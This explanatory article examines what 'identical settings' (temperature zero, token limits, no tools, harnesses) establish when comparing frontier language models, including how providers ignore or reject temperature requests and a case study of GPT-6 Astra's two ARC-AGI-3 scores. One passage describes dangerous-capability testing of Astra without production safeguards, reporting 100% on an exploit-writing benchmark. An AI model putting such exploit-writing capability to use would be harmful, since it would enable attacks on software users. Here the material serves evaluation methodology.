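# Comparing frontier language models under identical settings, at temperature zero and without tools: what the controls establish

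## How a model's answer is produced and which settings can be held fixed

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chatbot is such a model used through a conversation window. To find out which models are better at which tasks, evaluators ask them the same questions and count how often each gives a good answer. Evaluators tend to report that every model ran with the same settings, at temperature zero, with the same limit on answer length and without tools. *EVALOOOP* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), for example, tested 96 models on programming tasks at temperature 0, with at most 1,024 tokens for each piece of code or summary.

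Temperature, answer length and tools are inference settings, which someone chooses when running a finished model. They don't change the model itself, but they do change what it writes, sometimes enough to change its score. How much a claim of identical settings establishes therefore depends on what each setting affects.

### Tokens and their scores

A model reads and writes text in tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next, describes two stages in producing each token. First, the model takes all the text so far, known as the context, and computes a token score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher score means the token is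 more likely to come next, but the scores are not yet probabilities, because some are negative and they need not add up to one. Then a separate procedure, the decoder, uses the scores to pick one token. The software adds that token to the context and repeats both stages. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), this loop runs until the model produces a stop token or the text reaches its maximum length.

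Temperature affects only the second stage, when the decoder picks a token, and this is the only point where randomness is introduced deliberately. The first stage returns the same scores whenever the model, the context and the numerical conditions on the machine are the same. Commercial servers do not always keep those conditions constant, which is why outputs can differ even at temperature zero.

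Each token the model picks affects the scores of all later tokens, so two runs that first differ at the third token may finish with different arguments and different answers. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of twenty tokens.

### What temperature does

To turn scores into probabilities, the decoder applies this formula, in which z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature and p_i is the probability of picking token i:

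p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose, to keep it small, that the vocabulary has three tokens and the model has given them the scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the first token gets 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. The same calculation at other temperatures gives the following (rounding keeps some rows from adding up to exactly one):

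| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by a small T stretches the gaps between the scores. If one token scores one point higher than another, it is 2.7 times as likely at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the gap becomes two points and the ratio 7.4, and at T = 0.1 the gap becomes ten points and the ratio about 22,000. The order of the tokens stays the same. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, even the most improbable token keeps some chance at any temperature above zero.

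To choose a token from these probabilities, a sampling decoder draws a random number between 0 and 1. In the example at T = 1, a number below 0.67 selects the first token, one from 0.67 to 0.91 selects the second, and a higher one selects the third. About a third of runs would therefore begin with a token other than the top-scoring one. An algorithm generates the "random" numbers from a starting value called the seed, so an evaluator who can set the seed can repeat the same draws.

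Setting T = 0 in the formula would mean dividing by zero, so software given a temperature of zero switches from sampling to greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest score. At zero, the code of vLLM, an open-source program for running models, selects greedy decoding and disables the other sampling settings. If the requested temperature is 0.001, vLLM raises it to 0.01, logs a warning and continues to sample, though at 0.01 chance matters only between tokens whose scores almost tie. Hydari and Iqbal explain that when tokens tie exactly for the highest score, the formula's limit as T approaches zero would split the probability evenly among them, whereas a greedy decoder typically takes whichever comes first in the vocabulary.

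Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token at each step, which may not produce the most probable complete answer. Suppose an answer can open with "Yes" (probability 0.6) or "No" (0.4), and the most probable continuation has probability 0.3 after "Yes" and 0.9 after "No". Greedy decoding opens with "Yes" and produces an answer with probability 0.18, even though an answer opening with "No" has probability 0.36.

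Always taking the top token can also make a model repeat itself. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models use tools, ran the reasoning model QwQ-32B on 1,000 tasks and found 34 runs of degenerate repetition at temperature zero and 22 with sampling. The scores under the two settings differed little (75.47% and 75.60%), which is mild evidence that repetition was too rare to affect this model's score on this benchmark.

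### The other settings

Top-k and top-p trim the list of candidate tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the group grows when the model's probabilities are spread out and shrinks when one token dominates. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, cites this flexibility as the reason to prefer top-p to a fixed k. In the three-token example at T = 1, a top-p of 0.9 drops the last token and rescales the probabilities of the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. Neither setting affects greedy decoding, because the most probable token is always kept. In a methods section that reports "temperature 0, top-p 1", the temperature is therefore the only control.

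The token limit is the maximum number of tokens a model may produce in one response. When a response reaches it, the software stops generating, even in mid-sentence, and the answer is truncated. Every run has some limit, even if the evaluator didn't choose it. In vLLM's sampling code the default is 16 tokens, which can cut off an answer before the end of its first sentence.

The limit matters far more for reasoning models, which developers have trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. The tokens in this reasoning are called thinking tokens. OpenAI, which calls them reasoning tokens, says in its developer guide that a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem. Users of OpenAI's API cannot read these tokens but pay for them as output. The tokens also count towards the limit, so a model can reach it before writing any visible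 text.

Reasoning effort is a provider's setting for how much a model thinks. OpenAI's values run from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max". The accepted values and the default vary by model, so two models left at their defaults may be running at different settings. Some models don't allow reasoning to be turned off. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, rejects a request that sets the effort to "none".

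Tools are functions a model can call while it answers, such as a web search or a program that runs code. The model writes the call as text, and software outside the model runs it and adds the result to the context. In a comparison without tools, the evaluator offers no such functions, so a model that would normally look up a fact or run code to compute a sum must generate the answer itself, token by token.

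A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer puts before the user's message, such as to be brief or to decline certain subjects. It is part of the context, so it can shift every score the model computes. Evaluators can give all models the same system prompt or use none.

The harness is the software around the model that sends the prompts, manages the context, runs any tools and collects the answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the evaluation harness, which administers and grades the test, from the agent harness, which lets a model plan and act over many steps. It notes that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and its agent harness together.

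The last item, the endpoint, is the particular service through which a user reaches a model. It is easy to overlook because it is not a setting in the request. Several companies may offer the same open model, each using its own hardware and serving software, and their results may differ. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks language models, has launched an Endpoint Accuracy Index under the heading "Same Model, Different Accuracy".

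### Capability scores and compliance rates

Comparisons under fixed settings report a capability score, which is the share of test tasks that a model gets right under those settings. When a test repeats each task, evaluators often report the share of all attempts that succeeded, called pass@1.

A compliance rate comes from a different kind of test, in which the evaluator sends requests that the model is supposed to refuse, such as requests for help with a crime. The rate is the share of those requests that the model carries out. A lower rate is better, at least when every request deserves a refusal.

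The literature also uses "compliance" in another sense, and confusing the two can reverse the meaning of a result. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) gave arithmetic problems to three fairly small models, told them to output only the final number, and counted an answer as compliant if it contained nothing else. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, was compliant every time but got only 11.7% of the answers right under greedy decoding. Compliance in this sense measures whether a model follows formatting instructions. A high value is desirable, but it is little evidence of ability and no evidence of whether the model would help someone do harm.

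### Why evaluators hold the settings fixed

Papers most often justify temperature zero by its repeatability. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of character-level reasoning, used greedy decoding so that other researchers could reproduce its outputs, at least on the same version of the serving software. Fang and colleagues first checked whether greedy decoding would worsen their results. Their test has a model write a program, summarise it in words, rewrite the program from the summary, and repeat the process until the code fails. Averaged over 13 models and five runs, the models lasted 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling, so they chose greedy decoding for its repeatability. The average could still hide gains for some models and losses for others, but it is a reasonable basis for a default.

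Greedy decoding can also reduce the cost of a test, since one run is enough if the answer is the same each time. Grover ran 240 problems on three models, once each under greedy decoding (720 answers) and four times each at every temperature above zero (2,880 answers per temperature). At the prices of leading reasoning models, repeating a long test adds substantially to the cost.

Using the same settings for every model also makes the comparison fairer. If one developer's model ran at a carefully tuned temperature with a generous token limit and its rival did not, readers would have good reason to doubt the ranking. Fixing the values also stops the evaluator from adjusting them until a favourite wins. In practice, evaluations described as identical can still use different temperatures. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists identical conditions, including temperature,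 among its principles, but sets the temperature at 0 for models without reasoning and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value. Sometimes a shared temperature of zero is impossible. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 does not accept that setting.

Leaving out tools also separates the model from the software around it. A model with a good search engine may outscore a better model with a poor one, and readers could not tell from the score alone whether the model or the search engine made the difference. Without tools, the answer has to come from the prompt and what the model learned in training.

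### An invented comparison

Suppose an evaluator compares two models, A and B, on 500 exam questions and 200 requests that a model should refuse. Both models run at temperature 0, with a limit of 4,096 tokens and no tools.

| Invented results | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions answered correctly | 71% (355 of 500) | 66% (330 of 500) |
| Requests complied with that should be refused | 4% (8 of 200) | 9% (18 of 200) |

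Model A is ahead by 25 questions on the exam and by 10 requests on the refusals. The evaluator wrote in summary: "Under identical settings, A is both more capable and safer than B."

Can a reader conclude that A is more capable, or does the limit of 4,096 tokens happen to suit it? Would A still lead if both models could search the web and run code, as many users would let them? Would a second run produce 355 and 330 again? Is B more than twice as likely as A to help someone who means harm?

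## Choosing between identical settings, each model's best settings and settings in use

The evaluator in the invented comparison concluded that A is more capable than B. That could mean that A answers more questions correctly under the same conditions, that it can do more when each model has its best settings, that it does more for the same money, or that the people who use it get better answers. Testing each of these claims requires different settings, so an evaluator has to decide what the comparison is for before choosing them.

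*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), separates the grading of answers from their generation. Grading should always follow the same criteria, because otherwise the scores partly reflect the graders. How much to standardise generation, which includes the prompt and the inference settings, depends on the goal. If the goal is to learn what a model can do, testing it with a prompt that suits it badly reveals little. Evaluators have no settled convention. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the American standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

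### Four designs

Standardised benchmark suites mostly use identical settings. For ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, the nonprofit ARC Prize gives every model the same system prompt and no tools. This design supports the narrow claim that one model outscored another under these settings. Its great advantage is that nobody can tune the setup for a favoured model until it wins. Tuning a harness can greatly raise a score on some games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that researchers built harnesses around a few of the public games and ARC Prize then tried them on the rest. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of these harnesses. On another game it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. A leaderboard that allowed such harnesses would partly rank the people who built them. ARC Prize also points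 out that developers' self-reported scores differ in prompting and choice of test data, so they cannot be compared like for like.

Developers' own tables more often show each model at its recommended settings. These tables support the claim that one model does better than another when both run as their developers advise. OpenAI argued for this design in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). OpenAI trains its models to reason in private messages that stay in the conversation, and its products run them that way. A test that deletes those messages therefore runs the model under conditions it was not trained for.

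Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have another reason to look for each model's best settings. If a model fails to help with a cyberattack under a poor prompt, the result is false reassurance, because an attacker would look for a better prompt. These evaluators need to estimate the most the model can do, which may require going beyond the recommended settings. OpenAI did so when it tested its flagship GPT-6 Astra without the safeguards it uses in production. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, even though the version on sale refuses to write such attacks. The score is evidence of the model's ability, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know what the model will do for a customer.

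An evaluator who tries enough settings will find some that happen to suit the test questions. The International Network therefore recommends tuning on one set of questions and reporting the score on another, and suggests 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score as a starting point. On the invented exam of 500 questions, that would leave only 100 to 150 for the final score, making it less precise. In its launch tables, OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any level of reasoning effort. When scores vary by chance, the highest of several tends to be higher than the same run would score if repeated, and a model tested at more levels has more chances to benefit.

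For a buyer with a fixed budget, the useful comparison is at equal cost, which supports claims such as "for a dollar a question, B gets more right". ARC Prize makes this comparison possible by plotting each score against the cost of the run. ARC Prize (2025) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, while the best entry in its public competition scored 24% at $0.20 per task. The two scores come from different sets of hidden tasks, so they are only roughly comparable, but the ranking clearly depends on whether the buyer can spend twenty cents or two dollars per task.

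Equal token counts are a poor substitute for equal cost. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) compared a harness that drops old messages with one that keeps them all, using a small OpenAI model. The harness that drops messages used 10–16% fewer tokens but cost 2.9 to 4.0 times as much. The provider charges a tenth of the normal price for input it has recently processed and stored, and much less of the input qualifies for that discount when old messages are dropped. Equal cost also does not guarantee equal compute. ARC Prize uses retail prices, which include the provider's margin, so a price cut can change a ranking even when the models stay the same.

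The fourth design tests each product as users meet it, with its usual system prompt, tools and safeguards. It supports a claim about what a customer gets today, which is what a company choosing between two subscriptions wants to know. Artificial Analysis does something close to this in its Coding Agent Index. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 67 on that index when run inside Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The strongest argument for this design is that the test resembles actual use. A bank that wants an assistant for its customers, for example, should test it on customers' questions, with the instructions and tools it will have in service.

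Testing a product as people use it is more realistic, but the evaluator can't tell which part of the product produced the result, and the developer may change any part at any time. Tests through a developer's API don't show exactly how the product performs. OpenAI warns that its published scores may differ slightly from what ChatGPT would produce, because the system prompts and tools differ.

### What identical settings can establish

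If model A scored higher than model B, but A ran at temperature 0 and B at temperature 1, the temperature might explain the gap. The difference in temperature is a confound, meaning something other than the models that could have produced the gap. Running both models at temperature 0 removes it. The argument for identical settings is that any remaining gap must then be due to the models.

The first step is sound for any setting that takes effect, but it covers only the settings the evaluator equalised. Two models may share a temperature and a token limit and still run on very different endpoints.

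An arbitrary difference in temperature is plainly a confound, but a feature that a developer trained its model to rely on is harder to call one. If a model normally keeps its earlier reasoning and the shared harness deletes it, the evaluator has removed a difference between the runs but also part of how that model works. Whether this is fair depends on whether "the model" means the network alone or the network with the memory its developer designed for it.

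The conclusion also needs a premise that evaluators seldom state, which is that the shared setting treats every model alike. For a shared setting s, the gap is

gap(s) = score(A, s) − score(B, s)

If the evaluator moves both models to other settings, the gap stays the same only if both scores change by the same amount. When they change by different amounts, statisticians say that model and settings interact. Suppose that A and B take the invented exam again, this time each with its recommended settings and tools:

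| Invented exam scores | Identical settings, no tools | Recommended settings and tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 71% | 78% | 7 points |
| Model B | 66% | 84% | 18 points |
| A's lead | 5 points | −6 points | −11 points |

Both models improve, but B gains 11 points more than A, which turns A's lead of 5 points into a deficit of 6. The left column applies when choosing a model that will work without tools under those limits, and the right column applies when choosing a model to run as its developer recommends. The left column shows that replacing A with B, and changing nothing else, lowers the score by 5 points, but not that A is more capable whatever the settings. Because several things changed at once in the right column, the table cannot show how much of B's gain came from the tools and how much from the other settings.

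A's seller could also take one score from each column and report 78% against 66%, a lead of 12 points. B's seller could report 84% against 71%, a lead of 13. All four scores are correct, but each seller uses different settings for the two models and attributes the whole gap to the models.

Interactions of this kind are well documented for prompts. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compared the fixed prompts of HELM, a widely used benchmark suite, with more structured ones on six models. The order of the models changed on five of seven benchmarks when the researchers used the best-performing prompt. Smaller open models gained most, while OpenAI's o3 Mini was relatively insensitive to the prompt. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) collects similar earlier results, including a finding by Sclar and colleagues that how well a format works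 for one model correlates only weakly with how well it works for another. A shared prompt is therefore likely to suit some models better than others, even if nobody chose it for that reason. These studies don't show that a shared temperature has effects as large.

The same setting can also mean different things for different models. Each model splits text into tokens in its own way, so a limit of 4,096 tokens allows more text from some models than from others. OpenAI reports that its models use about one token for each character of an ARC-AGI-3 game board, which makes a limit of 175,000 tokens nearly the same as one of 175,000 characters. Lencevicius notes that for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the token limit takes effect later than the character limit. Reasoning effort has no common unit, because each developer decides what "high" means for its own models.

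According to TNW, GPT-6 Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 75% more per task at maximum effort. An evaluator comparing the two therefore has to choose between equal token limits, which allow more spending on Astra, and equal budgets, which allow Astra fewer tokens.

Identical settings can still be a good choice, but evaluators must decide which values the models share. Two evaluators could each give every model the same token limit, one using 4,096 and the other 64,000, and honestly publish opposite rankings.

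### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize reported that the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

Each game in ARC-AGI-3 has several levels, and a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. For each level, the evaluators divide the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model took and square the result, up to a cap. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%. Later levels have more weight, and an unfinished level scores zero. Both of Astra's scores come from the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps off the public internet but has to send to the provider's servers for testing.

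The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. At each turn, the Standard harness sends back the earlier moves and the model's visible replies, but not its hidden reasoning. When the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest part. The model can keep an insight only by writing it into its replies, and it can repeat the insight from turn to turn. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features of the provider's API. It preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and replaces old parts of a long conversation with a summary (compaction).

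ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of the run at each of six levels of reasoning effort (with costs rounded here to the nearest hundred dollars):

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
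| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, max for the Standard harness and high for the Provider Adapter harness. At the same effort level, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points (at max) to 80 (at low). Effort greatly affects scores in the Standard harness but hardly changes them in the Provider Adapter harness, where every score is above 96%. Because the effect of one setting can depend on another in this way, an evaluator who tested effort only in the Provider Adapter harness would conclude that it makes almost no difference to Astra on these games.

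Higher spending does not explain the higher scores, because the Provider Adapter run was cheaper at every effort level. Oddly, in the Standard harness the model did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, and the run at maximum effort was the cheapest. ARC Prize doesn't explain the first result, but chance may have played a part, since its policy is to test with a single run and no averaging. The policy also caps a run at $10,000, which all twelve of these runs exceeded.

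ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison because every provider's model gets the same minimal interface. The Standard harness supplies everything needed to solve the games and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should succeed under these conditions. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model performs with the memory features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize now labels the two kinds of result separately, and it does not claim that either score shows Astra is AGI.

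OpenAI used the higher score in its announcement, writing that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A table compares that figure with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that Astra ran in a harness with two changed settings, which it says better match real-world performance and do not specifically target the benchmark. The comparison with Sol has the same fault as the sellers' comparisons of A and B, because Sol's 7.8% comes from the Standard harness. TNW pointed this out in an article and admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the mismatch. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, so Astra leads by 55 points instead of 92.

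OpenAI had good reason to know that Sol's score was sensitive to these settings, because two months earlier it had reported that retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, with a sixth of the output tokens. The 38.3% can't replace the missing score, because Astra's 99.9% comes from different games. The mixed comparison exaggerates the gap between the two OpenAI models, but their order still looks correct, since Astra scored higher under the less favourable harness than Sol did under the more favourable one.

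The July result had already forced ARC Prize to say which settings it considers fair. François Chollet, one of its founders, accepted general API settings available to every customer but ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark. He acknowledged in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that letting providers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but he thought this acceptable as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported. His rule excludes the kind of harness that raised Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0.0% to 97.1%. Two providers' memory features may still differ in quality, so a gap between their models in the Provider Adapter harness may come from the models, the features or both.

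To find out which of those features matters, Lencevicius changed the Standard harness into the Provider Adapter harness one step at a time. He tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games, with one counted run per game for each version of the harness. The average score was 9.2% in the Standard harness and rose to 63.1% when the harness summarised old turns instead of dropping them. Removing the sentence in the system prompt that invites the model to carry notes forward lowered the score to 36.3%, and then sending back the model's own reasoning raised it to 71.8%.

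If the pattern holds more widely, much of the advantage does not depend on any provider's special features. Any evaluator could have old turns summarised in the same way for every model. The harness could then stay identical across models and come much closer to the conditions in which people use them. The evidence is thin, however. Lencevicius chose games on which the two harnesses were already known to differ widely, and two runs of the same model in the Standard harness on one of these games scored 58.2% and 18.1%.

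He has firmer evidence on when lost memory matters, from a synthetic test of 200 episodes in which a model sees a fact early and needs it later. With the full history, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna answered correctly every time. When the harness had dropped the fact, the model still succeeded in all 200 episodes if it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 if it could not, which is about what guessing among ten options would give. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 also succeeded in all 200 when it could look the fact up, but when it could not, it declined to choose an option and scored zero. The same harness can therefore do no harm on a task where the model can recover lost facts, yet cause almost every attempt to fail where it can't. On tasks of the second kind, a model that guesses will score slightly higher than one that doesn't.

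## Checking that a request for temperature zero takes effect

An evaluator who writes a harness can read its code to see which messages the harness drops. The temperature is harder to verify because the evaluator only requests it. The evaluator's script sends the value as a field in a message through a client library, and sometimes through a router (a service that passes requests on to many companies' models), to the provider's server, where the decoder may or may not use it. By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot had all stopped letting users choose the temperature of some of their newest models. For those models, a request for temperature zero may return an error message or an ordinary answer sampled at a temperature the provider chose.

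### What each provider accepts

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from a request unless its reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run at "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't, so they have no supported temperature setting. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a request that still includes a temperature fails or goes through.

According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 return a 400 error (invalid request) for any temperature, top-p or top-k other than the default, even with reasoning switched off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* applies the same restrictions to Fable 5.2. For Opus 5.5 the evidence is indirect. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the changes from Opus 5 that can break existing code, and none of them concerns temperature, so a request for zero should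 still fail.

Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google accepts requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k but ignores the values. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* confirms that this model ignores them too. Google plans to return an error in later generations. If it has kept to that plan, Gemini 4 rejects requests that include these settings, which an evaluator can check with one request.

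Google suggests other ways to make answers more predictable, including explicit rules in the system prompt and a response schema, which describes the format an answer must follow. These limit what the model may write, but the decoder can still choose at random among the permitted tokens. For example, a schema can restrict the answer to one of four letters, but the letter can still vary between runs. Fixing the seed does not guarantee the same response either, since Google's *Content generation parameters* describes this repeatability as only a best effort.

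Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, allows only one temperature for each model and mode. Kimi's *模型参数参考* (model parameter reference) lists 1.0 for Kimi K3 and K2.7 Code, and for K2.6 it lists 1.0 with thinking and 0.6 without. Any other value, including zero, returns an error. A newer English edition applies K3's restrictions to K3.1 Pro.

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its V4 Pro model, so anyone with the hardware (typically a server with eight large GPUs) can run it and choose the temperature. vLLM's guide to running the model, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, recommends 1.0, but an evaluator can still choose zero, and vLLM will then use greedy decoding whether or not the model is thinking. DeepSeek's own API may treat the setting differently in thinking mode, so an evaluator who uses it should test it first.

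The dates below show when the documentation carried each rule.

| Model | Documentation | Result of requesting temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI, November 2026 | Unsupported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI, November 2026 | Unsupported unless reasoning effort is "none" |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, undated | Error |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, November 2026 | Error |
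| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, November 2026 | Probably an error (inferred from Opus 5) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Google, July 2026 | Ignored |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google, undated | Ignored |
| Gemini 4 | Google, July 2026, on future generations | Error expected but unconfirmed |
| Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro, K2.7 Code, K2.6 | Kimi, November 2026 | Error |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on one's own server | vLLM, undated | Applied |
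| DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's API | None confirmed | Needs a test |

### Rejected, ignored or removed

If a model can't be run at temperature zero, an error is better for research than a setting the API silently ignores, because an error alerts the evaluator before publication. When the API ignores the setting, the request succeeds, the answers look normal and the paper reports temperature zero. A reviewer won't find the problem by reading the published code, because the code does set the temperature to zero. The evaluator has probably also asked each question only once, relying on greedy decoding to make the answers repeatable, so the paper presents a single random draw as a repeatable result.

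In the invented comparison, A might have sampled at temperature zero while the setting had no effect on B, which sampled at 1.0. The confound the evaluator meant to remove would remain, and the phrase "identical settings" would make readers less likely to look for it.

Ignoring the temperature setting makes sense for a product, because customers' existing applications keep working when they move to a new model. It is a problem mainly for people who need to know which temperature they used.

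Intermediary software can hide an API's rejection of a temperature setting. Anthropic's API rejects a temperature of zero for Opus 4.7, but the same request succeeds through the router OpenRouter, and the temperature has no effect. OpenRouter presumably removes the value before forwarding the request. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behavior for Sonnet 5. Routers are convenient for comparing models because one script can call them all with a single temperature setting, so studies that report identical settings may be especially prone to this problem. By contrast, LiteLLM, which also offers many models through one interface, warns that a non-default temperature returns a 400 error on Fable 5.1.

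Client libraries can remove the temperature setting before the request leaves the evaluator's computer. TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions* describes how an update to a library for building AI applications moved temperature and the token limit to a new place in the code. A script that still sets them in the old place fails a type check, an automatic inspection of the code before it runs. If nobody runs the check, the script still works, but neither setting takes effect.

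Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Python library stops with an error when a script sets a temperature, so the setting is not silently ignored. Crosley explains in *Anthropic Python SDK 1.0 Migration* that older models can still receive the temperature through a separate field called extra_body. If an evaluator fixes the error by only deleting the line that sets the temperature, models that would have applied the setting no longer receive it.

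Something similar may have happened to reasoning effort in ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The results include a row for effort "none", which OpenAI lists as unsupported for that model. If ARC Prize left the setting out of those requests, Astra would have run at its default level. In the Standard harness, the score and cost for "none" are close to those for "medium", which is the default for GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra. Running at medium would explain why Astra did better with "none" than with "low", but this is a guess from the numbers.

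### How the control changes which systems are tested

An evaluator who insists on temperature zero can include only models that accept it. From OpenAI's GPT-6 family, that leaves Terra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna with reasoning switched off. From Anthropic, it leaves older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which Anthropic permits a temperature or a top-p but not both. If a paper reports "temperature 0, top-p 1" for Sonnet 4.5, its requests can't have included both values. The requirement also excludes Google's newest Flash models and all the Kimi models in the table.

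The evaluator chose temperature zero to make the comparison fair, but this choice also introduced a selection effect by determining which models were included. A ranking of the remaining models may be accurate, but it leaves out Astra, Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, the models most readers probably want to know about.

Setting the remaining models to the same temperature may also make them differ in how much they reason. On the evaluator's own server, DeepSeek V4 Pro can reason at length at temperature zero, whereas GPT-6.1 Terra accepts that setting only with reasoning turned off. The evaluator could turn off DeepSeek's reasoning too, but would then be testing both models in a mode that few people would choose for hard problems.

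Giving up reasoning to control temperature looks like a bad trade. Fang and colleagues found almost no average difference between greedy decoding and sampling, whereas Astra's score in ARC Prize's Standard harness more than tripled when reasoning effort went from low to maximum. The two tests measure different things on different models, but they suggest that giving up reasoning may change results much more than controlling temperature does.

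Turning reasoning off to get temperature zero is reasonable when the model will be used without reasoning anyway. A company that sorts millions of short messages may want the fastest and cheapest mode, and may plan to run the model at temperature zero without reasoning. The evaluator should then report a result for "GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning off", because "GPT-6.1 Terra" alone would suggest the default of medium reasoning effort.

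### Four checks and what each can miss

The easiest check is to read the provider's documentation for the exact model version. "Claude Opus" is not specific enough, since the rule changed at version 4.7. Documentation can be confusing even when it is correct. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists a default temperature of 1.0 as if it were adjustable, although the API ignores any custom value, according to the same page. Kimi's parameter reference still explains what happens at temperatures close to zero, which none of the models it covers accept. A provider's documentation also can't show how a router or client library might change a request before it reaches the API.

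Next, the evaluator can send the model a request with temperature zero and, if that succeeds, another with an invalid value such as −1. A negative temperature would favour the lowest-scoring tokens, so software that reads the setting should reject it. If the second request also succeeds, software handling the request has probably ignored or removed the setting.

An error for a temperature of −1 is weaker evidence, because it shows only that some program read the value. A client library might reject −1 as out of range while the server ignores every value within the range. The test must also use temperature rather than another setting. Gemini 3.6 Flash returns an error for a custom frequency penalty (a setting that discourages repeated words) but not for a custom temperature. An evaluator who tested only the penalty would wrongly conclude that the API reports every setting it doesn't support.

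A test of the model's behaviour is more informative. The evaluator sends one open-ended prompt 20 times at temperature 0 and 20 times at temperature 1, with everything else as in the planned comparison, and compares how much the answers vary. A simple measure is the share of pairs of answers that match. If n_k is the number of times answer k appears in 20 runs, the share is

sum_k n_k(n_k − 1) / (20 × 19)

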